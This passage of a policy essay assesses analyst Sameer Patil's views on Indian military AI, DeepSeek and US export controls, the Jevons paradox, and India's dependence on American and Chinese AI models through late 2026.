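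Patil's broadest military lesson is that "there is no substitute for local, indigenous defence capabilities". One of Peri's examples supports him well. Russia offered to fit the BrahMos cruise missile to India's Su-30 fighters for $200 million, and India did the work itself for just under $10 million. But BrahMos is a joint project with Russia, and the air defence network included Russian and Israeli missiles. India benefited most from being able to connect and adapt its weapons, wherever they came from. Patil does accept that India should work with partners on advanced technology.

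The operation also brought money to India's defence start-ups, another subject on which Patil appears to have written nothing. Within days of the ceasefire, India began almost $5 billion of emergency purchases, about a quarter of its annual capital spending on defence, according to The News' *India's defence tech startups thriving*. By November 2026 drone makers were turning to military customers, but CNA's *'Geopolitics created the urgency'* (2026) reports warnings about their reliance on imported components and unpredictable military orders. Drones that need foreign parts give India less of the independence Patil has in mind.

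### Selective investment and human command

Manoj Joshi, a distinguished fellow at ORF, makes a more detailed case about military AI than Patil has. He estimates that India has around 38,000 of the specialised chips used to run AI, compared with hundreds of thousands in China and millions in the United States, though he admits that chip counts do not measure quality. Since India cannot match China everywhere, he wants it to invest selectively, in partnerships and in "asymmetric capabilities", which let a weaker power deter a stronger one. He also wants the army, navy and air force to share data so that AI can cross-check information from all three.

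Sindoor offers some support for this, since shared radar data and upgraded guns helped India a great deal without the most advanced AI. But Joshi never says which projects India should give up, and a policy of selective investment depends on that choice.

Since then the armed forces have moved towards sharing AI systems. In October 2026 the Indian AI company Sarvam signed an agreement with the Integrated Defence Staff, which coordinates the three services, to give all three access to the same models. The defence ministry's priorities for military AI include finding targets and speeding the flow of data from sensors to weapons, with humans overseeing operational decisions, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). These priorities go well beyond administration, logistics and training, the areas Basrur had expected to benefit first.

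Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal had made the same promise about human control in February, when he told an AI summit in Delhi that humans keep ultimate command responsibility, especially over the use of force. That promise will be hard to keep for drone swarms. The army acquired its first offensive swarm in 2023, reportedly able to strike at least 50 kilometres into enemy territory. If Kallenborn is right that people cannot control each drone in a large swarm, human command may be limited to deciding when and where to launch it. Patil has not said whether he would consider that enough human control.

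He also has not written about cheap attack drones, the next likely threat. In September 2026 a Turkish company agreed to supply Pakistan with 100,000 small attack drones over three years, with some local production. Syed Ata Hasnain, a retired general who once commanded Indian troops in Kashmir, warns in *Beyond Conventional War* that cheap drones could transform the proxy war there as well as conventional fighting. Patil has studied this mixture of terrorism and new technology for most of his career, but his work has dealt with malware rather than explosives.

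## India between the United States and China in AI

Patil makes his main argument about the AI rivalry between the United States and China in two articles written with Sauradeep Bag, an associate fellow at the Observer Research Foundation's Centre for Digital Societies. *US-China AI rivalry: Lessons for India* appeared in the Bengaluru newspaper Deccan Herald on 7 February 2025, and the foundation published *DeepSeek and the shifting tides of the US-China AI race* five days later. Both articles responded to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) that DeepSeek released on 20 January. Within days of the release, Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

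In the newspaper article, Patil and Bag argue that US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China, forced Chinese companies to do more with less computing power. The cheap models that resulted make AI available to developing countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Patil and Bag say India should work out where AI is shifting power and play "the long game" rather than chase parity with the United States and China. But they also see "no structural reason" why India cannot build a model like DeepSeek's, "except for inertia".

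### Did export controls make DeepSeek efficient?

Patil and Bag write that Washington wanted to slow China's progress in AI "but ended up accelerating its adaptability". The export controls of October 2022 may have had this effect. They set thresholds for a chip's processing power and for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then made versions of its chips for China, including the H800, with slower connections but the same processing power. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections leave those chips waiting for data. Engineers with H800s therefore had a strong reason to write software that moves less data between chips.

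John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, write that the controls appear to have forced DeepSeek to look for ways to be more efficient, for example in how it managed memory. NITI Aayog (2025), the Indian government's policy think tank, says only that the controls "might have played a role" in speeding up China's push for self-reliance.

But DeepSeek had a large supply of chips. In *DeepSeek and Global AI Innovation*, an ORF brief, Nandi and Balasubramani (2025) write that the company inherited a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips from High-Flyer, the investment fund behind it. High-Flyer had spent 1 billion yuan on the cluster, before the controls covered the A100. Its researchers told an Nvidia conference in 2022 that they had made the most of the cluster, so the search for efficiency began before the H800. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's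 *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* adds a reported 50,000 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

Some of DeepSeek's savings may have come from using American work. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek queried ChatGPT on a large scale and trained its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The famous training cost of under $6 million is misleading because it leaves out research, salaries and hardware. Nandi and Balasubramani cite an industry estimate of about $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for running them.

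The controls also did some harm to DeepSeek. According to The Diplomat (2025), its founder, Liang Wenfeng, openly acknowledged that the lack of the best chips was a serious problem. The controls probably influenced which savings DeepSeek's engineers looked for, but the evidence does not show that they caused its success. AI companies everywhere want to spend less on computing, and nobody can know how DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips. A safer conclusion is that the controls failed to prevent DeepSeek's efficiency, though this reflects a policy with gaps, since the H800 chip stayed legal for a year.

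Patil and Bag's more modest conclusion, that export controls are no "silver bullet", holds up well. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) goes further and argues that restricting chips no longer makes strategic sense, though restricting the most advanced chipmaking machines might. But American companies still led at the frontier a year after R1, as DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) reported, while China did well with cheaper models. That is roughly what one would expect if the controls had slowed China somewhat, although the Americans also had a head start and more money.

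### Parity and inertia

The apparently conflicting advice that India should match DeepSeek but not chase parity makes most sense if "parity" means matching the United States and China in everything: chips, data centres, research and the most powerful models. DeepSeek would then be a narrower example, a single company that builds a good model cheaply. India could leave the most powerful models to others and build ones that its own people and businesses can afford. This fits Patil and Bag's remark that innovation also means removing "the greatest obstacles".

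The reconciliation is incomplete because they also say an Indian company could compete with OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would mean parity for at least one company.

Even on the narrower reading, "inertia" is a poor diagnosis. Patil and Bag call DeepSeek a relatively unknown company that built its model quickly and cheaply, but it had a rich parent company and a large stock of chips. The two purchases that the Stanford authors describe total 60,000 chips. Many of these are now old, but the total is still well above Joshi's more recent estimate for all of India. Nandi and Balasubramani also point to Chinese state subsidies and to 48 official data exchanges and marketplaces where AI companies can buy large datasets.

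India faced American restrictions too. ORF America objected that Washington's new rules on AI exports covered India even though it belongs to the Quad, a grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia. Patil and Bag wrote that there was no structural obstacle, but these rules were one at the time. The Trump administration scrapped them in May 2025.

They themselves credit China's success partly to "relentless investment". A lack of investment in India could come from inertia, but it could also mean investors doubt they would get their money back. The government could fix inertia by making decisions faster, but doubtful investors need a reason to expect customers.

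Sarvam, the armed forces' new AI supplier, became a unicorn, a private company worth at least $1 billion, in June 2026. Organiser's *Sarvam becomes India's newest AI unicorn* (2026) reported that it had raised $234 million. This is good evidence that Indian developers can attract money and government customers. But the sum is about a seventh of the estimated cost of DeepSeek's servers, and at the end of 2026 the strongest models were still American and the best open-weight ones Chinese. The Institute of South Asian Studies (2026) in Singapore asks whether a homegrown Indian language model is "overambitious or essential". The answer depends a good deal on the model, because one that handles Indian languages well would cost much less than one that matches the American leaders at everything.

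### Jevons paradox and the Indian market

Patil and Bag end with the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Efficiency makes a resource cheaper to use, so demand may grow enough to raise total consumption. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied the idea to AI after R1 came out.

The paradox holds only when use grows by a larger factor than the computing per query falls, so Patil and Bag are right to say "if" it holds. Suppose an AI service gets 1 million queries a day and each needs 10 units of computing, for a total of 10 million units. A new model needs only 1 unit per query. If lower prices raise the number of queries twentyfold, the service uses 20 million units, twice as much as before. If queries rise only fivefold, it uses 5 million units, half as much, and if they rise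 tenfold, the total stays the same.

They infer that India's size could make it the next frontier in AI "usage and growth". The usage is plausible, but it would not make India a producer of AI. If all 20 million queries in the example came from Indians using an American or Chinese service, the company that owns the model would collect the revenue, and the computing might happen abroad. If an Indian company instead ran a downloaded Chinese model in Mumbai, the data centre's owner and staff would earn something, but the chips would be imported and the people who know how to train the next version would still be in China.

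India's position in 2026 looks much like the Takshashila Institution's description of it as a "consumer-integrator economy", strong in applications and involved in chip design, but dependent on imported computing and models. ORF Middle East (2026) describes the same split across the Global South, where AI use has spread widely while research, computing and investment are concentrated in a few places. Heavy use can help a country become a producer if local companies earn enough from applications to pay for research, or collect data that foreign rivals lack, but it doesn't guarantee either.

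Jevons paradox also weakens Patil and Bag's case against export controls. If cheaper models increase the total demand for computing, chips become more valuable and a country that cannot buy them is worse off. China could train an efficient model with limited chips and still struggle to serve everyone who wanted to use it. India could face the same problem, since it would need far more chips to serve its own population.

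### Access or dependency

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Patil and Bag welcome this kind of access, saying that Western models such as ChatGPT and Gemini had been "luxury goods" in the Global South. That is an exaggeration, since both had free versions. The benefit is larger for a start-up or hospital that wants to build its own service, because it can adapt a downloaded model and pay only for computing.

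Nandi, a fellow at Patil's centre, and Balasubramani, a former ORF intern, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They report that India accounted for about 20 per cent of DeepSeek's monthly users, second only to China. As companies build their work around DeepSeek, switching platforms becomes more expensive, and domestic developers find it harder to win customers. Nandi and Balasubramani expect this eventually to "stymie" innovation in countries that adopt DeepSeek. They also fear that China could set technical standards and gather economic intelligence if DeepSeek became entrenched in finance, healthcare and government.

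Nandi and Balasubramani base part of this case on a January 2024 brief by Patil and Prithvi Gupta about the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital infrastructure and cooperation abroad. They cite it as evidence that the programme has agreements with more than 40 countries and opens markets to Chinese technology companies. A year later, in the newspaper article, Patil and Bag treat a Chinese model mainly as an opportunity and say nothing about security, which is odd because Patil regards China as India's main cyber adversary.

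Some of the security objections apply only to DeepSeek's own app. Italy's ban and South Korea's temporary suspension were about how the company handled personal data. An Indian bank that runs the model on its own servers need not send any data to China. But a downloaded model keeps the biases from its training. In one test that Nandi and Balasubramani cite, 114 of R1's 125 answers on geopolitical subjects, including the Sino-Indian war, leaned towards China's position. That matters much more for a school or a newsroom than for a company that wants help with invoices.

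Lock-in is less of a worry with open-weight models than with ordinary software. Nobody can take back a model that a company has already downloaded, and the company can often replace it with one of many rival models. DeepSeek has since released V4, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

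India would still depend on Chinese companies for future models, and those companies can stop publishing the weights. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, Bloomberg reported. Patil and Bag are right about access to existing models, but Nandi and Balasubramani have the better argument about future ones.

American politicians now make a similar case about their own country. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees complained that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to bar the models from federal contract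 work and sensitive infrastructure. If Congress agreed, Indian software companies with American government customers would have a commercial reason to avoid Chinese models.

Dependence on American AI also carries risks, as India found when it had to wait for access to Claude Mythos. Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan warns that reliance on foreign AI could make India a "digital colony" (Hindustan Times, *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'*, 2026). He has an interest in making this argument because his company sells a domestic alternative, but the worry is reasonable.

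### Regulation, the Delhi summit and Washington

India's government has moved closer to the United States on AI while presenting itself as a voice for the Global South. On 13 February 2025, the day after ORF published Patil and Bag's second article, Modi and President Trump announced a technology partnership called TRUST. It includes a roadmap for building AI infrastructure in India with investment, financing and power supply, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Indian government.

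A year later India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits held in the Global South. The series began in Britain in 2023 with a discussion of the existential risks of advanced AI. India instead chose the themes of people, planet and progress, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety towards spreading the technology and using it for development, and notes that the United States endorsed the summit's declaration. American officials also promoted their country's chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" AI. At the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *India joins America-led Pax Silica supply chain effort*.

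At home, the government prefers to adapt existing law. According to the legal news site Mondaq, its AI guidelines hold that laws on information technology, crime and data protection can deal with misuse after slight changes, while regulators write rules for their own sectors. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article, calls for a body to test models for risk. Such tests would help a bank or ministry decide which Chinese models it could safely run.

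Patil has said much less about governing AI than about competing in it. In the newspaper article, he and Bag write that India's policies and regulations "appear increasingly aligned" with innovation, but they do not discuss any particular rule. The title of his December 2023 Deccan Herald article, *Ayes to AI, but with eyes open*, suggests support with reservations. He does not appear to have published anything on the Delhi summit. Two months after it, he wrote in Deccan Herald about AI, nuclear weapons and the war in Iran.

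His support for working with Washington is clearer, though most of the evidence concerns technology in general. In *Shaping the Israel-India-US defense technology partnership*, Patil argues that the three "tech-savvy democracies" should develop defence technology together. In *Democracy, Technology, Geopolitics*, a 2022 essay for the Observer Research Foundation, he and Vivek Mishra write that China's use of technology at home has inverted the principles of democracy. They also criticise large technology companies for helping to spread misinformation in India.

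The *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*, published by ORF America and the American technology policy group SCSP, contains more detailed proposals for cooperation on AI. It came out of four days of meetings with more than 120 experts in Washington and Delhi. Webindia123's *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption* (2026) reported that ORF's vice president, Rudra Chaudhuri, said in December 2026 that India could become such a model. Neither the compact's recommendations nor Chaudhuri's optimistic assessment comes from Patil.

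Patil supports cooperation among democracies and also welcomes DeepSeek. These positions are compatible if India buys its chips from American companies and lets its start-ups use whichever open-weight model is cheapest. They become harder to reconcile if Washington asks its partners to avoid Chinese models, and Patil does not appear to have said whether India should then give up American chips or Chinese models.
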